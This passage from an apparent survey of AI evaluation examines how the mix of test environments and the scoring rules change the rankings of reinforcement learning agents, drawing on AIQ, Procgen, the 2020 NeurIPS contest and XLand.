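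This rule still can't change the expected ranking of the agents. A program that never reads its input gives the same rewards whatever the agent does, and one that never writes can't vary the reward. Every agent has the same expected score in these environments, so removing them multiplies all differences between agents' expected scores by the same factor.

The time limit excludes about 10% of programs, which could change the agents' ranking if some do especially well in slow environments. If one agent leads by 1 point on the remaining programs, another could overtake it only by leading by more than 9 points on the excluded ones. Some of the excluded programs never finish a round, so they couldn't serve as environments anyway. Legg and Veness also tried a higher limit and saw no measurable effect.

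### Reversed rewards and shared programs

The bit that reverses rewards gives the scale a natural zero. If a program gives 100 for one action and −100 for all others, an agent that always takes the favoured action receives 100 per round in the normal version and −100 in the reversed one. Any agent that ignores its rewards behaves the same way in both versions, so it averages zero. An agent has to learn from its rewards to score higher.

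Reversal also pairs each of Leike and Hutter's heaven and hell environments with its mirror image, so a trap that depends only on the first action no longer affects the ranking. A later trap can still separate agents, because by then an agent has seen different rewards in the two versions and may act differently in each.

Legg and Veness ran every program in both versions, which reduces noise because lucky results in one tend to be offset by unlucky results in the other. For most agents, this improved efficiency by less than a factor of 1.5.

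Stratified sampling helped more, by a factor of about four. The test groups programs by length and by the patterns of symbols they contain, and estimates how much scores vary within each group. To improve precision, it then takes more samples from groups that are both common and variable. In one run, programs of up to ten symbols made up almost 40% of the distribution but only 20% of the sample. The test weights each group's mean by the group's true probability, so the average stays unbiased and the extra sampling of longer programs doesn't change the test distribution. If there were only two groups, with these shares, each short program would count double and each longer one three quarters.

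When the aim is to compare two agents, Legg and Veness recommend testing both on the same programs. The variance of the difference between their estimated scores is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Upsilon_A - \hat\Upsilon_B) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat\Upsilon_A) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat\Upsilon_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\Upsilon_A, \hat\Upsilon_B).$$

The covariance between two agents' scores is zero when they are tested on separate samples, but usually positive when they share programs, because an easy program tends to raise both scores. If the scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.8, sharing programs gives an equally precise estimate of the difference between them with a fifth as many programs per agent. The benefit is smaller for agents with different strengths, whose order depends most on the mix of environments.

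### The order of the agents

Legg and Veness compared six agents:

- Random chooses actions at random.
- Freq usually takes the action with the best average reward so far, and ignores observations.
- Q(0) is basic Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring after each observation.
- Q(λ) extends Q(0) by passing credit for a reward further back to earlier actions.
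- HLQ(λ) is similar but adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI approximates the theoretical agent AIXI. It learns a model of the environment and simulates possible futures before it acts.

They used 10,000 programs per test for every agent except MC-AIXI, which needs far more computing time. They also searched for good settings for each agent. In episodes of 100,000 rounds, scores rose in the order of the list, from Random at zero to MC-AIXI, which scored highest. Making MC-AIXI simulate more futures consistently raised its score, but giving its model a longer memory seemed to stop helping after a point.

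In shorter episodes, all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI fell in the ranking while the other five kept their order. The distribution of programs was the same, so the change in ranking came entirely from the shorter learning time. MC-AIXI's complex model takes longer to train, and Legg and Veness tried unsuccessfully to modify the agent to score well in short episodes too. An evaluator who reported only short episodes would have ranked MC-AIXI, the most powerful of the six agents, too low for any longer task.

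Legg and Veness then repeated the tests on different versions of the machine. They used 2, 10 and 20 symbols, enlarged the observations, and swapped the positions of reward and observation in the output. Learning took longer with more symbols or larger observations, but they describe the results as qualitatively the same.

As with Legg and Hutter's own examples, this stability is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the agents are extensions of others. For instance, Q(0) is Q(λ) with λ set to zero, so if the search for good settings includes zero, the best version of Q(λ) can't have a lower expected score than Q(0) in any mix of environments.

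The variations were also small compared with a change of language. Suppose BF had one extra instruction equivalent to a sequence of six existing ones. A 20-symbol program that used this sequence once would shrink to 15 symbols, and if all symbols are equally likely, the shorter version would come up more than 20,000 times as often as the original did. Legg and Veness expect a language built around lists to favour agents good with lists, and one built around logical rules to favour agents good with logic. They acknowledge that BF is a single data point, but find it somewhat encouraging that it was the first and only machine they tried. They suggest adapting the machine behind the C-test as a second one, since it would need little more than instructions for input and output.

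### Replications

Ondřej Vadinský repeated the experiments with newly sampled programs. *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (Vadinský, 2016), a set of slides, reports that the agents ranked in the same order as in the original experiments on the default machine. The four simpler learning agents scored within 1.4 points of their original results at every episode length. MC-AIXI scored 3.5 points higher than its original result in episodes of 1,000 rounds and 4.3 points lower in episodes of 100,000, possibly because Legg and Veness hadn't published its exact settings.

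Changing the number of symbols gave a different result from the original. With more possible actions, every agent except Freq scored lower, MC-AIXI's score dropped especially sharply, and the ranking of the agents changed. Larger observations affected only MC-AIXI's rank. Vadinský (2018) concludes in the published account, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, that the test depends on the reference machine and is sensitive to its settings.

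The order may have changed because of tuning. Vadinský used the same five configurations of each agent on every machine, and suspects that these configurations suited the five-symbol machine too well. Whiteson and colleagues would call this environment overfitting if the agents were meant to handle all of these machines. Retuning every agent for each machine would show whether the algorithms rank differently across machines or only these configurations do. Legg and Veness don't specify whether they retuned their agents, so both results could be right.

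An agent's settings affect its score. Vadinský tried 840 configurations of MC-AIXI on the default machine, and at 100,000 rounds the average scores of different groups of configurations ranged from about 27 to 52. Differences between agents were smaller than differences between configurations of the same agent. Some environment programs also satisfy the rule about reading and writing but can't separate the agents, because the reward depends only on chance or the program overwrites the agent's action with a random number.

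Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, compared Q-learning with two more recent kinds of agent that learn with neural networks, vanilla policy gradient (VPG) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). All three reached similar maximum scores with enough training, but differed widely when training was short. VPG and PPO started lower than Q-learning, and PPO improved faster than VPG. As with MC-AIXI, the comparison depends heavily on how long the evaluator lets the agents learn. This experiment also used the five-symbol BF machine, so it doesn't show how the agents would compare under another language.

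### People and Q-learning in small random worlds

AIQ compares only artificial agents. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, had already proposed a test that could also include people and animals. Their test adapts its difficulty to the agent and excludes environments with dead ends, which removes the inescapable heavens and hells that the worst theoretical results depend on.

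The first prototypes were much simpler. Each environment is a small network of cells containing the agent and two characters, Good and Evil. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits, and Evil leaves negative ones. Both repeat the same fixed sequence of moves. A generator randomly chooses this sequence and the connections between cells. The agent has to work out which character is which and where to go. Good and Evil differ only in the sign of their rewards, so an agent that moves at random averages zero.

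Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave such a test to 20 staff and doctoral students from a university department, and to Q-learning. Each took seven exercises in networks of 3 to 9 cells, with 20 to 80 moves per exercise. On a scale from −1 to 1, Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people 0.237, a difference that was far from significant. The reported statistics imply a 95% interval from a human lead of about 0.05 to a Q-learning lead of about 0.09. Although the sample was small, this rules out a large human advantage on this test.

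The conditions differed somewhat for Q-learning and the people. The researchers had chosen Q-learning's two main parameters from 400 combinations by trying them in random environments of this kind. The people had no such preparation, but they could use what they learned in one exercise in the next, while Q-learning started afresh each time.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test wasn't general enough, not that Q-learning is as intelligent as a person. They thought the distribution of environments might be the cause, because it gives high probability to simple patterns and leaves no room for rich interaction, since Good and Evil never react to the agent. They wanted more weight on environments where agents build on earlier knowledge and deal with other agents. Legg and Veness similarly suggested that the environments' simple random structure suits algorithms better than people.

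Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment could not test them because it used only one generator. It is also unclear whether people would do better on AIQ. When Legg and Veness looked through the environments they had sampled, they found the shortest ones uninteresting and many of those with about 30 symbols incomprehensible. A mathematically general distribution can still give little weight to the situations in which people do well.

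In a companion experiment, *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011) compared Q-learning with other artificial agents in the same kind of world. One was a "trivial follower", which moves to Good's cell whenever that cell is adjacent and otherwise moves at random. The experiment used 100 environments with 3 cells and 100 with 9, each run for 10,000 steps. The follower scored higher at first, but Q-learning overtook it after learning the pattern, which took longer in environments with more cells. In one example with 8 cells, Q-learning ended with a score of about 0.625 and the follower with just under 0.5.

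The researchers also estimated each environment's complexity by compressing a description of it. As complexity rose, Q-learning's final reward fell markedly, while the follower's hardly changed. Giving complex environments more weight would therefore reduce Q-learning's lead, and shortening the sessions could reverse it.

### Choosing the language on purpose

If every language favours some environments, a designer can choose a language that favours situations people care about. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, proposed sampling games from a language designed to describe games concisely. They pointed out that a designer can't stay neutral by weighting all environments equally, because no probability distribution can give the same positive weight to infinitely many environments.

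Their proposal handles slow environments more gradually than AIQ does. They define a game's complexity as

$$K = \ell + \log \tau,$$

where $\ell$ is the length of its description and $\tau$ is the time needed to compute one episode. With the logarithm in base 2, the sampling weight $2^{-K}$ equals $2^{-\ell}/\tau$. A game that takes twice as long to compute is half as likely to appear, where AIQ would keep it at full weight up to the time limit and then drop it.

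They also suggest splitting each trial into a learning phase and a scored phase, and letting the agent decide when to switch. An agent like MC-AIXI could then spend most of its time learning without losing points for early mistakes. But it would have to finish learning within the total time allowed, so the length of the test would still affect the ranking.

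## Experiments and a contest with procedurally generated games

Schaul and colleagues wanted a program to invent whole games. For Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues instead designed 16 games by hand and wrote a level generator for each. The agents in this section are mostly learning algorithms, which train on some levels and are then scored on others. Researchers can change which games count and by how much, or which levels the algorithms train on, and both kinds of change have altered how the algorithms rank.

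### From a seed to a level

Every level has a number, its seed. The game's generator feeds the seed to a random number generator and uses the resulting numbers to lay out the level, choose the images and place the objects. The same seed always gives the same level. Even the seemingly unpredictable movements of the enemies in Chaser follow from the seed. Seeds make it easy to keep training and test levels separate. For example, *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses levels 0 to 199 of each game for training and an unlimited supply from level 200 upwards for testing.

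All the games vary their images and backgrounds. They differ in what else the generator controls.

| Game | What the player does | What the generator varies |
|---|---|---|
| BigFish | Eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones | When and where fish appear |
| BossFight | Fights a large enemy ship | The enemy's health, rounds and attacks; meteors |
| CaveFlyer | Flies through caves to a goal | Caves, enemies, targets, obstacles, goal |
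| Chaser | Collects orbs in a maze and avoids enemies | Maze, special stars, enemies' starting points |
| Climber | Climbs platforms and collects stars | Platforms, stars, enemies |
| CoinRun | Runs to a coin at the far right | Platform sections, crates, obstacles |
| Dodgeball | Throws balls at enemies in a walled room | Walls, number and position of enemies |
| FruitBot | Steers through gaps and collects fruit | Barriers, gap widths, fruit and other objects, gates |
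| Heist | Finds keys to reach a locked-up gem | Maze, locks, keys |
| Jumper | Searches an open world for a carrot | Terrain, spikes |
| Leaper | Crosses roads and a river | Number of lanes, timing of cars and logs |
| Maze | Finds a piece of cheese | Maze and its size |
| Miner | Digs for diamonds under falling boulders | Boulders, diamonds, exit |
| Ninja | Jumps along ledges to a mushroom | Platforms, bombs |
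| Plunder | Sinks enemy ships and spares friendly ones | Ship types, timing and positions; wooden obstacles |
| StarPilot | Dodges and shoots in a scrolling world | Type and timing of enemies and obstacles |

Objects usually have an equal chance of appearing in any valid place. Kruskal's algorithm generates the mazes by removing randomly chosen walls until every cell is connected. Chaser's generator then removes more walls until no dead ends remain. Cobbe and colleagues believe that over 99% of levels in each game are solvable.

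The generators' code therefore determines much of the test distribution. The Maze generator draws each maze's size uniformly from a range between 3×3 and 25×25. Starting that range at 15×15 would have made the test harder without changing the rules or the goal.

### Two difficulty settings and one scale

Each game has an easy setting and a hard one, and each setting is a distribution of levels that vary widely in difficulty. The easy setting exists mainly to reduce the computing needed. Cobbe and colleagues recommend training for 25 million steps on it, compared with 200 million on the hard setting.

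The normalised return rescales each game's raw return with the constants $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ so that results can be averaged across games. $R_{\min}$ comes from training a policy that can't see the screen. In Jumper, where the only reward is 10 for finding the carrot, this blind policy averages about 3 on easy levels and 1 on hard ones. For most games $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. In StarPilot and FruitBot the practical maximum isn't obvious, so $R_{\max}$ is the score that PPO, the default learning algorithm in these experiments, reaches after 8 billion steps.

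These constants also act as weights. Maze, like Jumper, gives 10 for success and nothing otherwise, but on hard levels its $R_{\min}$ is 4, while Jumper's is 1. If an algorithm learns to solve ten more levels in every hundred, its raw return rises by 1 in either game. Its normalised return rises by 1/6 in Maze and by 1/9 in Jumper, so the same improvement counts 1.5 times as much in Maze.

### Training on few levels or many

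Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels of each game, always for 200 million steps, and tested the policies on levels not used in training. With small training sets, scores on new levels were much lower than scores on training levels in almost every game. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

Past a certain point, larger training sets also raised scores on the training levels in many games, which is surprising because more examples are usually harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues think the mix of levels acts as a curriculum, in which an agent can learn skills on some levels and use them on others. Their experiment with single levels supports this. For eight of the games, they picked one hard level on which random play almost never earns a reward and trained PPO on that level alone. It scored zero in all eight after 200 million steps. Two algorithms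 that both score zero on such a level look equally capable, even if their scores differ on a broader set.

In a further experiment, Cobbe and colleagues copied the usual way of training agents on Atari games, where the levels always come in the same order. The agent started each episode on the first level of a fixed sequence, moved to the next level when it succeeded, and returned to the start when it failed. In most games, agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers put the levels in random order, the agents were no longer competent, because they had learned almost nothing that helped them on levels in general. A leaderboard based on the fixed sequence would have ranked algorithms by how well they learn that particular sequence.

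Some comparisons held up when the training levels changed. Cobbe and colleagues compared four neural networks of different sizes and designs. Larger networks did better whether agents trained on the full distribution of levels or on only 500. The smallest network, a standard choice for Atari, hardly learned at all.

### PPO, Rainbow and the weights of games

Cobbe and colleagues also compared PPO with Rainbow, which combines several improvements to the method of estimating how much reward each action will bring. Both were trained and tested on the full distribution of hard levels. PPO performed much more consistently across the 16 games, but Rainbow was clearly better in several. The winner therefore depends on how much each game counts. Equal weights favor PPO because of its consistency, but an evaluator interested in games like those where Rainbow did best would choose Rainbow.

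The comparison also depended on how much effort Cobbe and colleagues put into Rainbow. With its default settings it barely learned anything, and it became competitive only after they ran it on eight parallel workers and averaged the workers' updates. They couldn't explain its remaining failures, so its low scores in some games may reflect an unstable implementation more than a limit of the method.

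Another comparison shows how close such a contest can be. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested seven methods on new levels, with ten training runs per method. These included their own method, IDAAC, and phasic policy gradient (PPG), an extension of PPO that trains its policy and its reward predictions in separate phases. The table gives the scores of these two methods in five of the games. The last column is calculated with Procgen's constants for easy levels.

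| Game | PPG | IDAAC | IDAAC's normalised lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 11.2 | 18.5 | +0.187 |
| StarPilot | 47.2 | 37.0 | −0.166 |
| FruitBot | 27.8 | 27.9 | +0.003 |
| BossFight | 10.3 | 9.8 | −0.040 |
| Ninja | 6.6 | 6.8 | +0.031 |

With equal weights, IDAAC leads by 0.003, which is nearly a tie. PPG leads by 0.043 if BigFish is removed, and IDAAC leads by 0.045 if StarPilot is removed instead. IDAAC's advantages add up to 0.221 and PPG's to 0.206, a ratio of 1.07. By the ratio rule, IDAAC is sure to keep its lead only if no game's weight grows by more than about 7% relative to another's. The individual results in BigFish and StarPilot are reliable, since both gaps are several times the variation between training runs, but how to combine them remains an open question.

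### The 2020 contest

*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, that ranked the same teams under two training distributions. Teams submitted code instead of trained agents. The organisers ran each submission from scratch on every game, with 8 million steps of training and two hours on one graphics processor, so the contest ranked learning algorithms. To make tuning to particular games less useful, the organisers built four new games (Caterpillar, GemJourney, HoverCraft and SafeZone) that participants never saw.

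The weights changed from round to round.

| Round | Public games and weight of each | Held-out games and weight of each | Training levels per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | CoinRun only | None | Unlimited |
| Round 1 | 3 games, 1/6 | 1 game, 1/2 | Unlimited |
| Round 2 | 6 games, 1/12 | 4 games, 1/8 | 200 |
| Final | 16 games, 1/20 | 4 games, 1/20 | 200 in one track, unlimited in the other |

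Held-out games made up half the score in rounds 1 and 2 but only a fifth in the final, a large enough change to reverse the order of two teams. Suppose one team averages 0.60 on public games and 0.40 on held-out ones, while another averages 0.52 and 0.50. The second team wins 0.51 to 0.50 with the round 2 weights, but the first wins 0.56 to 0.52 with the final weights. Only the top ten teams from round 2 reached the final, so the earlier weights also helped decide which teams competed in it.

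In the final, the generalisation track allowed 200 training levels per game and the sample efficiency track set no limit. The organisers scored the trained agents on 1,000 randomly sampled levels of each game.

| Team | Rank, 200 levels | Rank, unlimited | Score, 200 levels | Score, unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRI | 1 | 1 | 0.608 | 0.768 |
| MSRL | 2 | 7 | 0.529 | 0.670 |
| Alpha | 3 | 4 | 0.519 | 0.707 |
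| ttom | 4 | 9 | 0.494 | 0.639 |
| Gamma | 5 | 3 | 0.490 | 0.723 |
| zero | 6 | 8 | 0.470 | 0.643 |
| Xiaocheng Tang | 7 | 5 | 0.452 | 0.692 |
| Joao Schapke | 8 | 2 | 0.445 | 0.734 |
| Paseul | 9 | 10 | 0.396 | 0.585 |
| three_thirds | 10 | 6 | 0.369 | 0.692 |

TRI won both tracks, but the order below it changed a great deal. When the limit was lifted, MSRL fell from second place to seventh and Schapke rose from eighth to second. Mohanty and colleagues don't report a rank correlation, but their table has enough data to calculate one. Of the 45 pairs of teams, 27 have the same order in both tracks and 18 are reversed, so Kendall's tau is (27 − 18)/45, or 0.2. Two unrelated rankings of ten teams would have a tau at least that high about a quarter of the time.

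TRI accounts for all of this agreement. Both tracks rank the teams in the same order in all nine pairs that include TRI. Among the other nine teams, 18 pairs agree and 18 are reversed, so tau is 0. Adding the organisers' PPO baseline, which came last in both tracks, raises tau to 0.35. Tau therefore also depends on which competitors are counted, and a few very strong or very weak ones can make two rankings look more alike than they are in the middle. The selection of the ten finalists had already removed many weaker teams that might have done badly in both tracks.

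In most of the reversals, both leads were clear. In 11 of the 18 reversed pairs, each team led by at least 0.02 in the track it won. For example, MSRL beat Schapke by 0.084 with 200 levels and lost by 0.064 with no limit on levels.

The teams' methods suggest a reason. An algorithm does well with few levels if it avoids memorising them, and with unlimited levels and only 8 million steps if it learns quickly. MSRL used ordinary PPO with very thorough tuning and a penalty on large network weights, which discourages overfitting. Schapke stored past experience and trained on it repeatedly to learn more from each step. But the team called zero doesn't fit this pattern, because it also built on a method that reuses experience and ranked lower with unlimited levels than with 200.

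Several features of the contest limit what its tau can show about test distributions:

- The two tracks differed in the training levels, while the source of the test levels stayed the same. The reversals are between learning algorithms under two kinds of training. They don't show how a fixed set of trained policies would reorder if the test changed.
- Teams could enter different code in each track, so some changes in rank may come from a change of algorithm.
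- Each team's score was the best of three trials, which favours erratic algorithms. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of three is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. The final table gives no measure of the spread between trials, so it is hard to say how many of the smaller reversals would recur.

### Comparisons across settings and suites

*Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) makes a more controlled comparison by changing one component of an algorithm, the part of the network that processes images, and testing it in several settings. The usual design, Impala, passes on a value for every position in its processed image. The Impoola variant averages over all positions first, which makes it less sensitive to where things are on the screen.

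With PPO, Impoola did better on new levels in both the easy and hard settings, and also when agents trained on the full distribution. It also did better with deep Q-learning, so none of these changes altered the ranking of the two designs across the whole suite.

Results varied more in individual games. On easy levels Impala did better in CoinRun and Ninja, especially early in training, but on hard levels Impoola finished ahead in both. Both games always keep the player in the centre of the view, and Trumpp and colleagues suspect that information about position helps in such games at first but later encourages overfitting. Only 4 of Procgen's 16 games have this kind of view, so the suite's mix of games favours Impoola. The change in level distribution may not fully explain the reversals, because the hard runs also used 1,000 training levels instead of 200 and lasted four times as long.

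Trumpp and colleagues also tried two techniques that other researchers had developed for algorithms like Rainbow. One removes connections from the network during training, and the other resets inactive neurons. Neither improved PPO on Procgen. Trumpp and colleagues suggest that the change of algorithm or the short training might be the reason, but their experiment doesn't separate the effects of these from the effect of changing the games.

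Larger reversals appear between Procgen and other suites. Aitchison and Sweetser (2022) introduced DNA, an algorithm that uses separate networks for choosing actions and predicting rewards. DNA beat PPG by a wide margin on five Atari games, but on Procgen's hard levels PPG averaged 0.75, DNA 0.65 and PPO 0.49. Aitchison and Sweetser had expected DNA to struggle on Procgen because it learns only from its latest experience. PPG keeps a large store of past experience, which helps when each episode may use a different level.

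The evidence for this reversal is stronger on Atari than on Procgen. On Atari, DNA's developers ran both algorithms themselves and also tried PPG with other settings, which made little difference. On Procgen, they ran DNA once per game and took PPG's scores from its developers. Their PPO scored 0.49 there, while PPG's developers had reported 0.58 for their own version. That 0.09 gap between two versions of the same algorithm is almost as large as PPG's lead over DNA.

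The order of PPO and Rainbow also varies across suites. On 57 Atari games, Aitchison and Sweetser's carefully tuned PPO had a median score of 224 and Rainbow 223, where 100 is roughly the level of a human player. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) tested agents in Minecraft, where an agent earns a point for each of 12 steps towards finding a diamond. Rainbow scored 6.3 and PPO 5.1. They had tuned Rainbow for Minecraft but used the same PPO settings everywhere, so tuning may explain part of the gap.

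In the same experiments, Hafner and colleagues' Dreamer, which learns a model of its environment and practises inside it, clearly outperformed PPO in all seven suites they tried and in Minecraft, using one configuration. An evaluator could weight those benchmarks in any way and still rank Dreamer above PPO. However, PPO scored higher in at least one individual game, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge (2,368 to 1,852), and Dreamer only matched another algorithm, PPG, on Procgen.

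### How agents act and which levels they draw

Some seemingly technical choices also interact with the mix of games. PPO's network gives a probability for each action, and an evaluator can either draw the agent's action at random from these probabilities or always pick the most probable one. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, tested 48 trained networks on eight games both ways and compared them with completely random play on the same levels.

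In Miner, networks that sampled their actions averaged 5.93 on new levels. The same networks scored 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, which is worse than the 1.17 from random play. Sampling was also better in CoinRun and Heist. Taking the most probable action was better in FruitBot, by 25.8 to 22.9, and in five of six BossFight runs. Averaged over all eight games on Procgen's scale, sampling scores 0.19 and always taking the most probable action scores 0.05, a figure calculated from Keshari's results. If the test included only FruitBot and BossFight, taking the most probable action would score higher.

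Team Gamma had run into this problem in the 2020 contest. Its agent got stuck in one place when it always took the most probable action, but sampling seemed to make it die too early, so the team settled on something in between. Keshari found that 11 of 12 published Procgen codebases test on held-out levels, and that all 11 sample the actions of agents like PPO. So most published comparisons of such agents sample actions, though nine of the 11 codebases never set this explicitly when they run the test.

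Keshari's results for Heist are a rare case in which the same trained agents were scored on different sets of levels. After 25 million steps, agents with the standard Impala network averaged 7.14 on their training levels, and agents with a modified network averaged 6.75. On new levels the modified network scored higher, at about 3.3 to Impala's 2.7. But random play scores 3.15 on those levels, so neither design had clearly learned anything that carried over to them. Whether the difference between the designs was statistically significant also depended on which new levels were drawn, with p-values ranging from 0.028 to 0.27 across three draws.

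## Experiments in large generated task spaces

Procgen's designers wrote the rules of 16 games by hand and used a generator only for the levels. XLand, a 3D environment from DeepMind, generates the rules as well. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents in XLand and then scored them on tasks they had not seen before. A test could cover only a tiny part of XLand's task space, so the researchers had to decide how often each kind of task would appear in the test.

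### How XLand builds a task

An XLand task combines a world, a game and the policies of any other players.

The generator builds the world, which is the physical starting point, by filling a grid with floor tiles and ramps under constraints that keep neighbouring tiles connected. It then adds coloured objects and up to three players. Each player has a gadget that either freezes objects or briefly removes an object or a player from the world. A grid of 9 by 9 tiles allows more than $10^{16}$ layouts.

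Each player has a goal built from simple relations, such as being near something, standing on it, seeing it or holding it. A goal can offer several options, for example "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or see the opponent". In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is to stay out of sight. Each player knows only its own goal. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and a player earns 1 point for every step in which it meets its goal.

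The other players are part of the tested agent's environment, so playing Capture the Flag against an opponent that stands still is a different test from playing it against a skilled one.

XLand has more than $10^{37}$ two-player games if each goal has three options with three relations each. Stooke and colleagues found that random combinations almost never produce a fully competitive game, in which the two players can't both score at the same moment. Their generator therefore starts with a random game and edits its goals until the game comes close to chosen levels of competitiveness and balance (roughly, how evenly matched the two goals are). This means the designers decide what share of the games in an XLand test are competitive.

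### Training tasks and test tasks

Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent much. Before an agent trains on a proposed task, both the agent and a policy that acts at random play it ten times. The agent trains on the task only if

1. the agent seldom gets a high score,
2. the agent usually beats the random policy by some margin, and
3. the random policy does poorly.

DeepMind trained several agents in parallel, each with its own thresholds for these conditions. When one agent clearly outperformed another, its network and thresholds replaced the weaker agent's, with small random changes to the thresholds. Each agent's training distribution therefore depended on its own progress. In later stages the filter selected stronger opponents and more competitive games, although DeepMind had not programmed it to do so. Removing the filter cut the agents' 10th-percentile score by about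 65%.

The test set stays fixed, and Stooke and colleagues deliberately spread it across different kinds of task. Many of its worlds come from a separate training run, where an agent learned to find an object while the worlds evolved. A new world entered that run only if the agent succeeded in at least one of 100 attempts but fewer than half. Early worlds were simple and later ones complex, so the researchers sampled worlds evenly across the run. They also added worlds with features that rarely came up, such as a central island or a narrow doorway between two areas.

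They sorted the games into bands of competitiveness and balance and took the same number from each band. Within each band, they also balanced the games by number of options and relations. Because each band counts equally, the mix of games depends on where the bands begin and end.

The test pairs each of 1,678 combinations of world and game with each of seven co-players, which makes 11,746 tasks. One co-player never moves and another acts at random, so 29% of the tasks have a co-player that pursues no goal.

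### Why the scores are percentiles

Raw rewards differ too much between tasks to average meaningfully. Suppose the highest possible return is 800 in one task, where the agent starts beside its target, and 40 in another, where reaching the target takes almost the whole episode. Improving from 400 to 440 in the first task raises an agent's average as much as improving from 0 to the maximum of 40 in the second.

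Stooke and colleagues divide by the best result that known policies can achieve. For agent $\pi$ and goal $g$, the normalised score is

$$\frac{\text{perf}(\pi, g)}{\max_{\pi'} \text{perf}(\pi', g)},$$

where perf is the average return across worlds against the most damaging co-players in a reference population. The maximum runs over all mixtures of policies in that population. Nobody knows the true optimum for so many games, so the best known result has to stand in for it.

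They then describe each agent with 51 numbers, its scores at the 0th through 50th percentiles, instead of a mean. A 10th-percentile score of 0.8 means that the agent scores at least 0.8 on 90% of the games. One agent ranks above another only if it scores at least as high at every percentile and higher at one or more. If neither agent meets this condition, the two are unranked relative to each other.

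They did this because a mean can hide complete failure on a small share of tasks, especially when there is no particular target distribution. They wanted agents with broad competence and few total failures. Stopping at the median means that an agent that scores zero on more than half of the games gains nothing from excelling at the rest.

Percentiles still depend on the mix of games, sometimes more than the mean does. Suppose agent A scores 0.8 on 92% of games and 0 on the others, while agent B scores 0.5 on every game. A leads at the 10th percentile by 0.8 to 0.5. If the games where A scores 0 grow from 8% to 16% of the test, A's 10th percentile drops to 0 and B leads. A's mean falls only from 0.74 to 0.67, still well above B's 0.5.

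Even a lead at every percentile can vanish when the mix changes. Take a test with equal numbers of X games and Y games:

| Agent | Score on X games | Score on Y games |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Suppose Y games make up half the test. A scores 0.2 on them and 1.0 on the other games, while B scores 0.9 on them and 0.1 on the others. A is ahead at every percentile, although B is far better at every Y game. If Y games make up 80% of the test instead, B's median is 0.9 and A's is 0.2. If A had beaten B in every environment, A would still be ahead after this change.

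### A standard that moves with the agents

DeepMind trained its agents in five generations and used a validation set, separate from the test set, to guide the training. After each generation, the best agent joined the validation set as a co-player and part of the reference population. This made the opponents stronger and raised the scores used for normalisation, so a validation score of 0.8 in the fifth generation reflects better performance than the same score in the third.

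This kind of revision can also change the order of agents that haven't changed. For example, say the best known return in each of two games is 50. Agent A gets 40 points in game 1 and 20 in game 2, while agent B gets 20 and 38. A newly trained agent then gets 100 points in game 1, which doubles the best known return there and puts B ahead of A.

| Agent | Game 1 | Game 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
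| A, before the revision | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| B, before the revision | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| A, after the revision | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B, after the revision | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.48 |

Before the revision, the agents' lower scores are equal and A's higher score beats B's, so the percentile rule ranks A above B. After the revision, A has the better low score and B has the better high score, so the rule no longer ranks either above the other. B now has the higher mean, because the discovery in game 1 halved the value of every point earned there. To compare agents from different generations on such a scale, researchers must rescore them all with the same version, and the ranking may still depend on which version they use.

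For their published results, Stooke and colleagues avoided the problem by using the test set, where the games, co-players and normalisers never changed, so scores from different generations can be compared. Between the second generation and the fifth, the 10th-percentile score rose from 23% to 82% and the median from 79% to 112%. The share of tasks in which the agent scored at all rose from 91% to 95%.

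A median above 100% means that the final agent outperformed the older policies that set the scale. Its normalised scores were highest on competitive games and on goals with many relations, which are among the harder tasks, probably because the reference policies were weak there. A high normalised score can therefore reflect weak reference policies as well as a strong agent.

### Held-out tasks and hand-made tasks

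The final agent scored in all but 5% of the test tasks, and those were all impossible, even for a person. Some, for instance, required an opponent to hold a certain object, which a player can't force.

The agent did less well on some of the 42 tasks that the researchers designed by hand. Several of these have a chasm that players can't climb out of. No training world had one, and the agent fell in. It also failed a task in which it had to lead a co-player onto a particular floor, although the co-player would follow it anywhere. After about 30 minutes of extra training on that task, it succeeded consistently. So an agent that succeeded on every solvable task from the generator still failed in simple situations that the generator didn't produce.

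*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) introduced DeepMind's next agent, AdA, and made XLand more varied by adding rules that transform objects. For example, when a black cube comes near a yellow sphere, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. Some rules may be hidden from the player, and some lead to dead ends. AdA gets several trials at each task, and its score is the reward in the last one. Its network weights stay fixed during the test, but it remembers earlier trials and can use them to work out the rules.

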